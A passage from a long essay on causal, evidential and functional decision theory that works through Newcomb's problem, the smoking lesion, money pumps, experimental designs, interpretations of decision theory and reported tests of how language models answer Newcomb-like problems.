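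Cyclic preferences break an axiom that both theories share. Suppose someone prefers a $2 voucher to $1.50 in cash, the cash to a coin toss for $3, and the coin toss to the voucher. If they will pay 10 cents for each swap to something they prefer, three swaps bring them back to the option they started with, 30 cents poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Cyclic preferences are harder to interpret when a predictor is involved. A person might prefer one box to two, two boxes to a sure $2, and the sure $2 to one box. But the predictor is predicting a choice between different options in each comparison, so the person can reasonably have different beliefs each time about what the box contains. The preferences form a real cycle only if the person's beliefs about the options stay the same.

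Finally, an experimenter can reword a problem. Suppose a participant is holding the dollar and can hand it back in one version, while in another they can leave it in a clear box. If they keep it in the first version and leave it in the second, perhaps they dislike giving money back. A better test changes only the order of the four outcomes in the instructions. If a person then chooses differently, while agreeing that the payoffs are the same and giving the same estimates of the predictor's accuracy, neither theory explains the switch unless the person was indifferent between the options.

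An analyst could still claim that the reordered problem offers different options. The Stanford entry describes a similar defence of transitivity by John Broome, who thinks that if the context affects how someone sees an option, a full description of the option should include that context. Redescribing options this way is sensible when we can say what the person cares about, but if we do it after every reversal, no choices could violate an axiom.

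### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion together

Combining Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion gives four possible pairs of choices. "Simple EDT" means EDT without the tickle defence.

| | Abstains | Smokes |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | Simple EDT | FDT |
| Two-boxes | None of these | CDT |

Extra beliefs can change which pair of choices a person makes. An evidential reasoner who notices a craving, and thinks smoking would give no further evidence about the gene, will one-box and smoke, as a follower of FDT would. If they also know their own inclination about the boxes well enough, they will two-box and smoke, as a causal reasoner would. A causal reasoner who sees more than a t/M chance that their choice influences the box's contents will one-box and smoke, so this pair of choices isn't good evidence for FDT.

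The bottom-left cell is also inconclusive. An evidential reasoner falls in it if they believe the statistics about the gene but think the predictor is guessing. So does a causal reasoner who trusts the description of the boxes but suspects that smoking causes cancer. With the textbook's values, where smoking is worth 1 and cancer is worth −10, this causal reasoner should abstain if they think smoking raises the risk by more than 10 percentage points. Many participants could have that suspicion, since smoking does cause cancer.

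Experimenters could instead use Huw Price's example, discussed in *Egan and Agents*, of Coco, a chocolate lover who gets migraines. The state that precedes a migraine also makes people eat chocolate, but the chocolate doesn't cause the migraine. Coco should eat the chocolate according to CDT, but not according to simple EDT.

The paper contrasts this with Andy Egan's case of a button that kills all psychopaths. Suppose Paul is deciding whether to press it, and he values killing all psychopaths at 1 and his own death at −50. If he currently thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, pressing has a causal utility of 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, so CDT recommends it. If pressing would make him 90% sure that he is one, its evidential value is 0.1 − 45 = −44.9, so EDT recommends against it.

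Eating the chocolate and not pressing the button therefore fits neither theory in its simple form, though it is probably what most people would do. *Egan and Agents* reports that philosophers untrained in decision theory strongly agreed, in informal polls, that Paul shouldn't press. It proposes a revised EDT that is meant to recommend both choices. When a reasoner can tell in advance that their evidence would mislead them, they assign the hidden fact the same probability under each act. But applying this test requires knowing which facts are causally independent of the choice, so the revised theory loses one of EDT's attractions, that it needs no causal notions. A causal reasoner might also refuse to press if they update as they deliberate, since leaning towards pressing is evidence of being a psychopath.

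### When a perfect causal reasoner looks inconsistent

A person can follow one of the theories without mistakes and still be certain to lose money. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, showed this for CDT with a two-step problem called Newcomb insurance. A person first chooses between one box and two, then bets on whether the predictor was right.

In this illustration, the opaque box may hold $100, the other box holds $10, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. A bet that the predictor was right wins $20 if it was and loses $60 if it wasn't. The opposite bet loses $20 if the predictor was right and wins $60 if it was wrong.

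| Choices | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Two-box, then bet "right" | $50 | $30 |
| One-box, then bet "wrong" | $80 | $60 |
| One-box, then bet "right" | $120 | −$60 |
| Two-box, then bet "wrong" | $170 | −$10 |

A causal reasoner who hasn't thought ahead takes both boxes. Their choice is then evidence like any other past event, so they become 90% sure that the predictor was right and bet that it was. One-boxing and betting that the predictor was wrong would have paid $30 more whatever was in the box. To an observer, the person seems to have ignored what their choice showed about the box when choosing, then staked $60 on that same evidence.

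An evidential reasoner one-boxes and bets "right", which pays $50 less than the last row in both columns. When the choice is evidence about which column is actual, CDT recommends comparing options column by column and EDT doesn't, so the result is a bigger problem for CDT.

Causal theorists can reply that nobody chooses a whole row, and that each choice was best when the person made it. They can also point out that a causal reasoner would foresee the bet. For such a reasoner, one-boxing is better if they think the box is more than about 56% likely to be full, and two-boxing is better otherwise, so their first choice depends on what they expect themselves to do. Neal argues that the insurance problem can't arise without fantastic technology. He accepts that CDT may become unstable if the predictor simulates people's thoughts, but thinks reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to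 a sensible decision.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer can take one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. A box that someone buys therefore holds $3 with probability 0.25, so the buyer loses 25 cents on average.

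A causal reasoner buys a box anyway, while an evidential reasoner buys nothing. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities the causal reasoner gives to the predictor having predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box holds money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The causal utility of buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

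Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier step. The salesperson made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The causal reasoner expects to buy a box on Tuesday. On Monday they view that purchase as a future event rather than a present choice, and expect to lose 25 cents on it, so they pay to cancel. They lose 20 cents for certain, when refusing both offers would have lost them nothing.

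Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies a causal theorist might give, including that nobody could predict a causal reasoner well enough. But the seller only needs to predict better than chance. With 55% accuracy, for example, the seller could put $2.10 in the box instead of $3 and still earn about 5 cents per sale. People are predictable in similar situations. One online program had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

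The buyer could toss a coin the seller can't predict. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin, and a seller who sees the toss could respond by emptying both boxes. Without a coin, requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help, because buying either box makes the other look better, and buying nothing makes both look worth buying.

Another defence of the Monday payment is that CDT already recommends different things at different times in Newcomb's problem. A causal reasoner would pay to commit to one-boxing before the prediction but would two-box afterwards, because they can no longer influence what is in the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. A causal reasoner could instead follow the policy they would have chosen in advance. This avoids the 20-cent payment, but it doesn't avoid the expected loss when there is only one decision.

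The most promising way to repair CDT may be to give up precise probabilities. A buyer who considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by the probability that is worst for it will buy nothing, but will still two-box in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard their case as "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. That seems fair if a theory of rationality should prevent predictable losses, but a causal theorist can still hold that the buyer who loses money did the best they could given their beliefs.

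Evidential reasoners can make choices that look just as strange. In an exercise from the textbook chapter, a demon threatens to show a person what is in the opaque box unless they pay £100,000. A person who sees the contents will take both boxes whatever is inside, so a demon that predicts correctly 95% of the time has probably left the opaque box empty. The person can expect about £51,000 if they refuse and £850,000 if they pay, so under EDT they should pay to avoid free information.

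Someone following CDT exactly can end up paying 20 cents to escape an offer they could have declined, and an experimenter who saw this might wrongly conclude that the person follows no theory. A loss spread over several decisions therefore doesn't rule out either theory. The test with the die avoids this problem because the closed-box choice is a single decision, and the person learns nothing about the box by making it.

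### An experiment that could separate the hypotheses

A useful experiment would vary the predictor's accuracy and the sure sum for the same participants. Suppose the opaque box may hold $12, and the experimenter has built a statistical predictor like Neal's that is right 77% of the time whichever choice a person makes. Replacing some of its predictions with coin tosses lowers the accuracy without deceiving anyone. Using the real prediction 93% of the time gives an accuracy of about 75%, and using it 37% of the time gives about 60%. The experimenter then finds the largest sure sum that each person will leave behind at each accuracy.

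| Hypothesis | Coin toss | 60% accurate | 75% accurate | Open box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| CDT with a 20% chance of influence | $2.40 | $2.40 | $2.40 | $0 |
| EDT | $0 | $2.40 | $6.00 | $0 |
| Equal weight on CDT and EDT | $0 | $1.20 | $3.00 | $0 |
| CDT with $1.50 for not being greedy | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |

The second row assumes that the person believes they have the same influence over every closed box. A person whose sum falls as accuracy rises would fit none of the rows.

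The experimenter should seal all the predictions before the first choice, so that one-boxing early on can't affect later boxes. They should pay for a single choice picked at random and show no results until the end. Half the participants should estimate the predictor's accuracy for both one-boxing and two-boxing before they choose, and the other half afterwards.

To detect errors, the experimenter could repeat each problem five times among other tasks, listing the outcomes in a different order each time. Someone who means to two-box but slips one time in ten would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of one-boxing all five times.

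Morris and colleagues' result suggests also varying when the prediction is made. For half of the participants, the predictor could make its prediction after the choice, using only information collected before the choice. If participants believe this, the change should make no difference under CDT or EDT, but people who feel that they can influence what hasn't happened yet should one-box more often.

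FDT needs a separate test because it may recommend two-boxing against a predictor that relies on group statistics, which is more like the lesion than like a copy of the person's reasoning. The experimenter could add a prisoner's dilemma and match some players with a partner who explained their answers to practice problems the way the player did, and others with a partner who only shares their age and education. If both kinds of partner are equally likely to choose as the player does, and players know this, EDT predicts the same amount of cooperation with each. A follower of FDT should cooperate more with a partner who reasons as they do.

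One drawback of repeated choices is that people learn about their own inclinations as they choose. According to the tickle defence, this self-knowledge gives an evidential reasoner less reason to one-box. If one-boxing declines over the session only among people whose early choices fitted EDT, self-knowledge is a likely explanation.

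## What does a failure to fit show about the agent and about the model?

An experiment like that might find people whose choices match none of its rows. Philosophers and economists disagree about what it takes to follow a decision theory, and what we can conclude about these people depends on which view we take. On the as-if account, choosing as the theory recommends is enough. Mentalists think the person must also have the beliefs and desires the theory refers to, and that these must produce the choice. Interpretivists think people have whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of their behavior as a whole.

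An invented participant, Nora, faces Newcomb's problem on Monday with the standard sums and a predictor that is right 95% of the time for either choice. She can "take only the opaque box" or "take both", and she takes only the opaque box. On Tuesday the predictor makes a new prediction. The sums and the predictor's record are the same, but the instructions now say that Nora can "keep" or "leave" a thousand dollars. She keeps it. She also says that she would smoke in the smoking lesion case.

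CDT predicts the smoking and Tuesday's choice, but not Monday's. EDT with the tickle defence predicts the smoking and Monday's choice, but not Tuesday's. FDT makes the same predictions as EDT if the predictor modelled Nora's reasoning.

### The as-if account

Many economists hold that preferring one option to another just means choosing it, or being disposed to choose it. On this view, called revealed preference theory, probabilities and utilities are only a compact way to record a pattern of choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong version in 2008, in which two economic theories that imply the same choices have the same content. Dietrich and List (2016) criticize this version in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. An evidential reasoner who thinks the predictor is right 54% of the time chooses exactly like a causal reasoner who believes they have an 8% chance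 of influencing the box. In Gul and Pesendorfer's view, an economist would have no further difference between these two people to discover.

The account is attractive mainly because it is general. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that people choose out of habit, on impulse, from duty or after long calculation, and that researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. If we treat the psychology as a black box, one model can cover all these choosers, provided their choices are consistent.

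Nora's choices between the boxes aren't consistent, so no single ranking of the two acts can summarize them. An as-if theorist could treat one of the choices as noise or use different numbers for each wording. For example, a causal reasoner who gave influence a probability of 0.002 on Monday and 0.0005 on Tuesday would make all three of Nora's choices. An as-if theorist needn't ask whether Nora actually reasoned this way. But any number above 0.001 would fit Monday and any number below it would fit Tuesday, so the model has explained little so far. It would be more useful if the same numbers predicted new choices. These two predict that Nora will give up as much as $2,000 under Monday's wording but only $500 under Tuesday's.

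Even an as-if theorist has to know something about what Nora was thinking. Thoma accepts that a model must describe the options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs about them. If Nora saw the two wordings as different offers, her choices don't conflict. The experimenter can't tell from the payoffs alone whether she saw them that way.

Dietrich and List raise the more basic objection that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Likewise, an economist who records only choices can still treat them as evidence of beliefs and desires. Beck (2024) argues in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that recent philosophical defences of the as-if view also fail.

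### Why a representation theorem doesn't reveal beliefs

Representation theorems derive probabilities from an agent's preferences, but Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that this doesn't establish what the agent believes. We can represent an agent as having those probabilities even if the agent doesn't have the corresponding beliefs, just as we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic.

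Their main example is about Sherlock Holmes, whose preferences obey all the axioms. A blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and values but doesn't change his preferences. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and is confident that a certain act would do so, yet he still prefers the act that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same beliefs and values as before, although he no longer has them. Ruling out such a state of mind would require a further claim about psychology, which the theorem doesn't supply.

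The numbers in the theorem also depend on the rule we combine them with. Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that we can replace every probability p with 9p + 1, adjust the rule, and get the same preferences. Suppose someone gives a box a 0.6 probability of being full, and a bet is worth 10 to them if it is full and nothing otherwise. The bet's expected utility is 6. The new numbers are 6.4 for "full" and 4.6 for "empty". The new rule multiplies each value by its number, subtracts the value once, and adds up the results:

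(6.4 × 10 − 10) + (4.6 × 0 − 0) = 54

Every bet scores nine times its expected utility, so the ranking is unchanged.

That example may only be a change of scale, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* treats it this way, but argues that other rival representations describe different states of mind. In one kind, the value of money can depend on the hidden fact, as when someone might enjoy each dollar less after finding the box empty.

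| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the box is full | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Value of a dollar if it is full | 1 | 1.6 |
| Value of a dollar if it is empty | 1 | 0.4 |

For both people, probability times value is 0.8 for a dollar received if the box is full and 0.2 for a dollar received if it is empty. They therefore rank all bets on the box the same way, though one thinks it is probably full and the other thinks the chances are even. Savage's theorem gives the first person's probabilities only because it assumes that a dollar is worth the same whether the box is full or empty.

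Zynda's own response was that only comparisons are real, such as thinking one thing more likely than another. Meacham and Weisberg object that we also need to say how much more likely someone thinks it is, for example to explain why some decisions take longer than others. Some of the tests in Newcomb experiments would still be possible on Zynda's view. To find out whether a participant puts the AI's accuracy above two thirds, we could ask whether they think the AI is more likely to be right than a die is to land on one of four chosen numbers.

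Bradley (2004) notes in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* that decision theorists have rarely separated measuring beliefs and desires from justifying claims about what makes them rational. An experimenter faces the measurement problem and needs more evidence than a set of choices to solve it.

### The mentalist account

Dietrich and List argue that we should treat beliefs and preferences in economics as physicists treat electrons. Scientists normally accept that the things their best theories refer to are real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories, and our best theories of choice refer to beliefs and preferences. On this view, a belief is at least partly a state that represents the world for an agent, and a preference is one that motivates action. The theory can describe these states in a simplified way, so a mentalist needn't claim that Nora multiplies probabilities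 by dollars in her head, or that economists should study her brain instead of her mind.

A mentalist would ask what produced each of Nora's choices. Perhaps on Monday she pictured the earlier one-boxers getting rich, and on Tuesday the word "leave" made her think about losing money. If so, she followed neither theory on either day, although CDT recommended what she did on Tuesday. An experimenter could test this by using Tuesday's wording for a problem in which her choice determines what goes in the box. If she still keeps the thousand, she wasn't choosing it for its effects.

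A person can also act against a belief they really hold. Meacham and Weisberg point out that many people who know cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. Similarly, someone might be certain that the box is already full or empty and still find it hard to reach for the thousand. An as-if theorist might describe this person as having a small credence that their choice affects what is in the box. A mentalist can say that the person has no such credence and that something else interfered with the choice.

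One difficulty for mentalists is that they may have to say hardly anybody follows either theory, even outside Newcomb's problem. CDT and EDT both weight values by probabilities, and Kahneman and Tversky found in 1979 that people reliably depart from expected utility when choosing between some kinds of lotteries. A participant's failure to fit either theory might therefore have nothing to do with causation or evidence. Giving participants ordinary lotteries with stated odds and no predictor would help to test this.

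Thoma raises another difficulty. Everyday explanations use broad desires, such as wanting coffee, but preferences in a decision model are about very specific situations, such as drinking coffee on a morning when one isn't running late and there is enough left for a flatmate. She finds it implausible that people have a separate attitude to each such situation, even when they choose sensibly. Nora probably had no attitude to "leaving $1,000 when a predictor with a 95% record has already acted" before she read the instructions. Thoma thinks it is better to treat the model's preferences as a record of choices, and to infer from it the broader desires behind those choices.

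### The interpretivist account

Interpretivists accept that people have beliefs and desires but deny that these could fail to match behavior as completely as they do in Holmes. David Lewis, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett each defended a version of this view. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, quotes Lewis as saying that a set of credences counts as yours because you are disposed to act in "more or less the ways that it rationalizes". Credences that didn't fit your dispositions to a considerable extent wouldn't be yours. Under Davidson's similar principle of charity, we should avoid interpreting people as irrational when a more sensible reading of their behavior is available.

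"More or less" leaves room for mistakes. Nora presumably pays her bills, looks before crossing the road and usually takes the larger of two sums. This all makes sense if she has ordinary beliefs and wants money, and one odd switch between boxes doesn't change that. If she behaved like this all day, paying to lose money and then denying it, we could no longer say what she believed or wanted.

But the rest of Nora's life provides little evidence about which theory she follows, because the theories usually recommend the same act. Her three choices don't settle the question either. An interpretivist can therefore say that Nora has beliefs and desires, but that it is indeterminate whether she is a causal or an evidential reasoner. A mentalist would be more inclined to keep looking for the process that produced her choices.

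Interpretivism's weak point is that its defenders don't say how much misfit is too much. Meacham and Weisberg make a related objection to the claim that expected utility theory describes people approximately. If "approximately" is loose enough, the claim is trivially true. To be interesting, the theory has to describe people better than equally simple and general theories do, and they think several theories from psychology describe people better than it does. An interpretivist could use one of those theories instead, but would then lose a reason for expecting Nora to fit either CDT or EDT.

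### Explaining a choice and judging it

We might want a theory to explain what Nora did, predict what she will do next and advise her. José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009) that no single version of decision theory can at once explain and predict action, guide the agent and let others assess the agent's rationality. Buchak (2009), in a review of the same title, finds this mostly convincing.

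Rewording is one of Bermúdez's main cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs for a disease that threatens 600 lives. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the first program was described as 400 people dying, most preferred the gamble, though the outcomes were the same. We have to treat the two descriptions as different options to explain these choices, because people responded to the difference, but as the same option to criticize them. The same applies to "leave the thousand" and "take only the opaque box", so if we list them separately to explain Nora's switch, we can't use the same model to criticize it.

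John Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This is sensible, but we would need to know which preferences are rational before we could use it to judge Nora.

Another difficulty is that Nora chooses on two different days. On Tuesday, she has to decide by what she believes and wants then, and her choice on Monday gives her no reason to choose the same way again. An observer who calls her inconsistent is treating her as one agent across both days. Bermúdez thinks that assessing and explaining action require treating a person as one agent over time, while guiding action requires taking the person's point of view at the moment of choice.

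Okasha (2015) argues in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that we should treat beliefs and utilities as psychologically real when we use the theory to describe people, but that we need the behavioral reading when we use it as a norm. Meacham and Weisberg seem to disagree about norms, because if a person's utilities are by definition whatever their choices maximize, nobody who has utilities can fail to maximize them. The behavioral reading can still require choices to be consistent with each other. Nora could conclude from it that her choices on the two days clash, but not which one to change.

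Bermúdez goes further and concludes that decision theory can't fill any of its roles, because each depends on the others. Buchak is less convinced, because an assessor can use facts that the agent couldn't use while deliberating, so a theory may be good for judging choices even if it can't guide them. For example, we could fault Nora for missing that the two offers were the same, even though she couldn't have reasoned from a similarity she hadn't noticed.

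### Four explanations of a misfit

Nora may have made a mistake. Meacham and Weisberg describe people who would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. It would become trivial that people maximize utility if we always adjusted their utilities to fit what they do, for example by saying that these people especially enjoy a bargain on groceries. Usually we look for something that interfered, such as an impulse or a habit, and people try to do better next time. The best evidence of a mistake would be Nora dropping one of her choices after seeing the two wordings side by side. She might do this only to look consistent, so the experimenter should check whether she keeps her new answer when given a third wording a week later. Switching more often when hurried or distracted would also suggest a mistake.

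The theory may also be wrong as a norm. We can't learn this from the choices alone, however many people make them. It would be some evidence if people who understood the arguments for both theories stood by their choices and gave a reason that also made sense of other cases. Price offers such a reason for one-boxing on Monday and smoking. He holds that beliefs about causes constrain the conditional probabilities used in EDT, and that this is part of what causation is. On his view, a sufficiently uncanny predictor involves a strange kind of causation, so people should take one box. In more realistic cases, they should do as causal theorists recommend. If Price is right, Nora's Monday choice and her smoking may both be rational, but his view gives her no reason to change her mind when the instructions use the word "leave".

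Nora may also have understood the two problems differently. Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who likes large apples. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small, the guest takes the small one. The guest is being polite by never taking the biggest, but the choices look inconsistent because the medium and small apples were available both times. Other motives, such as wanting the host's approval, would produce the same choices. We could tell these motives apart by asking the guest, or by seeing what they take when nobody is watching.

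The experimenter should ask Nora how accurate she thought the predictor was under each wording and whether she thought she could influence it. She may also dislike giving up money that already seems to be hers. If she reasons evidentially, one-boxing on Tuesday was better by $899,000 in expected money, so avoiding that feeling would have to be worth more than $899,000 to her. If she reasons causally, her Tuesday choice needs no explanation, but she must have had a reason worth over $1,000 to her to take only one box on Monday.

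Finally, Nora may have no settled rule for a case this rare. Thoma notes that psychologists who study consumers describe an "adaptive toolbox" of strategies, from which people choose according to the circumstances. Ordinary life gives people little reason to develop a strategy for acts that are evidence of something they don't cause. If so, Nora should be slow and unsure, sometimes switch even when the wording stays the same, and choose steadily in familiar decisions. If she reliably takes one box under Monday's wording and keeps the thousand under Tuesday's, she does have some rule, though it isn't CDT or EDT.

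Meacham and Weisberg warn against claims like "Nora would follow causal decision theory if her preferences were consistent." They compare such claims to the claim that if people were perfect utilitarians, they would have no bodily desires. People could become perfect utilitarians in many ways, and psychology gives us no reason to expect one over another. Nora could likewise become consistent by always taking one box or by always taking both.

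### When an inconsistent agent can be rational

If Nora's beliefs and wants were the same on both days, CDT, EDT and FDT each recommend making the same choice twice. So if any of these theories is the right norm, one of her choices was a mistake, whichever theory that is. According to CDT, the mistake was Monday's choice, which gave up $1,000, while according to EDT it was Tuesday's, which was far more expensive.

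Nora can still be rational if something relevant changed between the two choices. She might have read the case for two-boxing on Monday night and been convinced. Lewis, a committed two-boxer, called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked", so a thoughtful person could reasonably change sides. If the deadlock means that both choices are permissible, choosing differently on two days is no more irrational than ordering different meals. The switch would be harder to defend if Nora thought that one of the choices must be wrong and changed only because of the word "leave".

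We can also call her rational in a broader sense, as interpretivists do, because she responds to reasons in most of what she does. One unexplained switch is weak evidence against that, especially in a problem that was new to her. The evidence would be stronger if she saw the conflict, agreed that nothing relevant had changed, and kept switching even though she lost something she cared about by doing so.

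Consistent choices don't prove that someone is rational either. In another of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, Jones most wants to drink a glass of fine whisky but pours it down the sink. His preferences can still obey every axiom, because someone who disapproves of drink could have the same ones. Similarly, suppose a man always takes both boxes, though he wants the million and believes that taking one box would put it there. His choices look like those of a perfect causal reasoner, but given his beliefs, taking one box is the right choice under CDT, and he gives up $999,000 every time.

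## Do language models choose as either theory predicts?

Researchers have also used Newcomb-like problems to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In two informal tests, every model that gave an answer took one box. In a larger experiment, most models cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when told that the other player was similar enough to them, roughly as evidential decision theory recommends. But some models changed their choices when the wording changed, and a few gave answers that fit neither causal nor evidential decision theory.

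### What the models understand

People whose choices fit neither theory may have misunderstood the problem, so Greene and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a comprehension question. The best language models would probably pass such a check. DTBench, from the research organisation Redwood Research, uses 537 multiple-choice questions to test how well models reason about predictors and copies of themselves.

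According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions have correct answers. Caspar Oesterheld, who devised the seller of boxes with Conitzer, wrote most of them, and a second expert checked every answer. One question is whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before a predictor offers her transparent boxes. Answering it requires working out what changes if she can't see the money.

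The other 130 questions are about attitudes, and decision theorists disagree about the answers. One is about cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies, where the second doesn't see the first's choice. An answer can agree with only EDT, only CDT, both or neither.

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the 407 capability questions right, compared with the 40% expected from random guessing. If a model this accurate gave answers that fit neither theory, misunderstanding would probably not be the reason. Misunderstanding is harder to rule out for the older and smaller models in most of the tests below.

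Oesterheld and four co-authors published the first version of the dataset in 2024 as *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. Attitudes varied a lot between the models of that time, but those that did better on the capability questions leaned more towards EDT. A model's answers to abstract questions about the theories also tended to agree with its answers about particular cases.

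Perhaps all models lean towards EDT and the better ones just make fewer slips in applying it. Oesterheld and his co-authors tested this by comparing capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. Among models that understood a scenario equally well, the more capable ones still leaned further towards EDT. Anthropic found a similar association when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, as Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) mention in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*

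But Emery Cooper, one of DTBench's authors, counted 33 attitude questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Sixteen of these are poor evidence of its attitudes, because they ask about things like the strength of an argument for one theory, and a person can find an argument strong without accepting its conclusion. Cooper thinks EDT and FDT recommend the same answer to 13 of the other 17. The two theories seldom disagree on DTBench, so a high EDT score mostly shows that a model rejects CDT.

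### Every model took one box

The blog post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025) asked nine models from seven companies, with web search turned off, "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" All nine chose one box, although Mistral's model did so only when the author insisted on a choice.

The models gave different reasons. GPT-4o argued that an inclination to two-box would be evidence of an empty box. Claude Sonnet 4 compared the problem to playing against a perfect copy of itself. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that an AI is deterministic, so a predictor with a model of the AI's reasoning would foresee its choice. None mentioned functional decision theory (FDT).

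The question only names the problem, so a model has to take the set-up, and any views about the right answer, from its training text. One model, o4-mini, filled in the predictor's accuracy as more than 99%. A model that copied specialists would probably two-box, since 73% of the decision theorists in the 2020 PhilPapers survey leaned towards two boxes and 20% towards one. A model that copied LessWrong would one-box, since 63% of the forum's members one-boxed in a 2013 survey and 7% two-boxed.

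The post quotes one answer per model, which can't show how consistent each model is. If every model two-boxed one time in ten, there would still be about a 39% chance that all nine would one-box when asked once.

Early in 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* tested seven newer models: Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2. The prompt asked for their "personal answers" to Newcomb's problem and to Sleeping Beauty, a probability puzzle. (A "thirder" gives one of the two main answers to that puzzle.) Again, all of them one-boxed.

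The author warns that the word "personal" may have influenced the answers and that a rigorous test would repeat the question thousands of times. Asking for the "right answer" instead usually led models to object that there isn't one. Small changes in the prompt also affected the models' stated confidence.

### One-boxing and smoking

In the same conversations, the author asked the models for their personal answers to the smoking lesion problem. Qwen3-Max declined because of the word "personal". The other six said they would smoke, though Kimi did so with low confidence.

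FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, and some of the models mentioned FDT in their answers. The post therefore suggests that the models are closest to FDT, but notes that a sophisticated evidential reasoner could also smoke. Such a reasoner would rely on the tickle defence. A language model has no craving for cigarettes to notice, but it can still use this defence if it answers on behalf of an imagined smoker who does have the craving.

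The models may also have memorized the answers. Nearly everyone, including many one-boxers, thinks it is fine to smoke in this problem. A model that gave the most popular answer to each problem on a forum like LessWrong would one-box and smoke without applying any theory. The order of the questions could have mattered too, since each model had already chosen one box and might have answered the smoking question to be consistent with that choice.

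Giving models the same problem under a different description would help show whether they are remembering an answer or reasoning. One DTBench question has the structure of a smoking lesion problem but a different story. According to Cooper, FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both recommend the equivalent of smoking, but Claude Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining. This suggests that a model's answer to the famous problem may not carry over to less familiar ones, though the evidence is a single question and a later model than the one in the informal test.

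The 2025 post describes another possible mismatch. In some early trials, models were less likely to cooperate with a copy of themselves than to one-box. A model that one-boxes and then defects against its copy fits neither CDT nor EDT if it trusts the copy to match its choice as much as it trusts the predictor. The post gives no figures for these trials, so we don't know how common this was.

FDT disagrees with EDT plus the tickle defence about Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker, so an experimenter could separate the two theories by asking about either problem, again with an unfamiliar story.

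### An opaque box with one dollar more

The 2026 test also checked whether the models would change their answers if the opaque box might hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. Brian Tomasik had suggested this version in a comment on an earlier survey. Hedging between CDT and EDT favors one-boxing with the standard amounts but two-boxing in this version.

Six models answered. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, and Gemini stayed with one box but became much less confident. DeepSeek assumed that the predictor was right 99% of the time and calculated:

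V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

V(two-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

Two-boxing has the higher expected payoff by about $19, so EDT recommends it, as CDT always does. With the standard sums and the same predictor accuracy, EDT recommends one-boxing. DeepSeek's two answers therefore match EDT's recommendations. With the nonstandard sums, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy is above 99.95%.

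A model that switches could be following EDT, which is a principle for comparing expected payoffs and requires the switch when the predictor is 99% accurate. The post suggests instead that such a model wasn't reasoning from principle, only following an expected-value calculation that happened to favor one box when the sum was large.

Claude made a similar argument for staying with one box. It wrote that the problem's logical structure hadn't changed, so its answer shouldn't either, and that any temptation to switch was probably a mistake. Staying with one box is right under EDT if the predictor is perfect, because one-boxers then get $1,001 and two-boxers get $1,000. The prompt didn't state the predictor's accuracy, so Claude may have assumed it was perfect. Even with a perfect predictor, someone who hedges between CDT and EDT should one-box only if they are more than 99.9% sure of EDT.

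Grok's answer is harder to defend. Like DeepSeek, Grok calculated about $990 for one-boxing and $1,010 for two-boxing, but it then chose one box. By its own figures, that choice fits neither CDT nor EDT. FDT doesn't explain it either, since one-boxing has the lower expected payoff even if the whole correlation runs through Grok's decision procedure. Perhaps Grok had learned "take one box" as the answer to Newcomb's problem, and the calculation barely affected its choice. The post describes only one such answer, so it could also have been a one-off mistake.

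### Cooperating with a similar player

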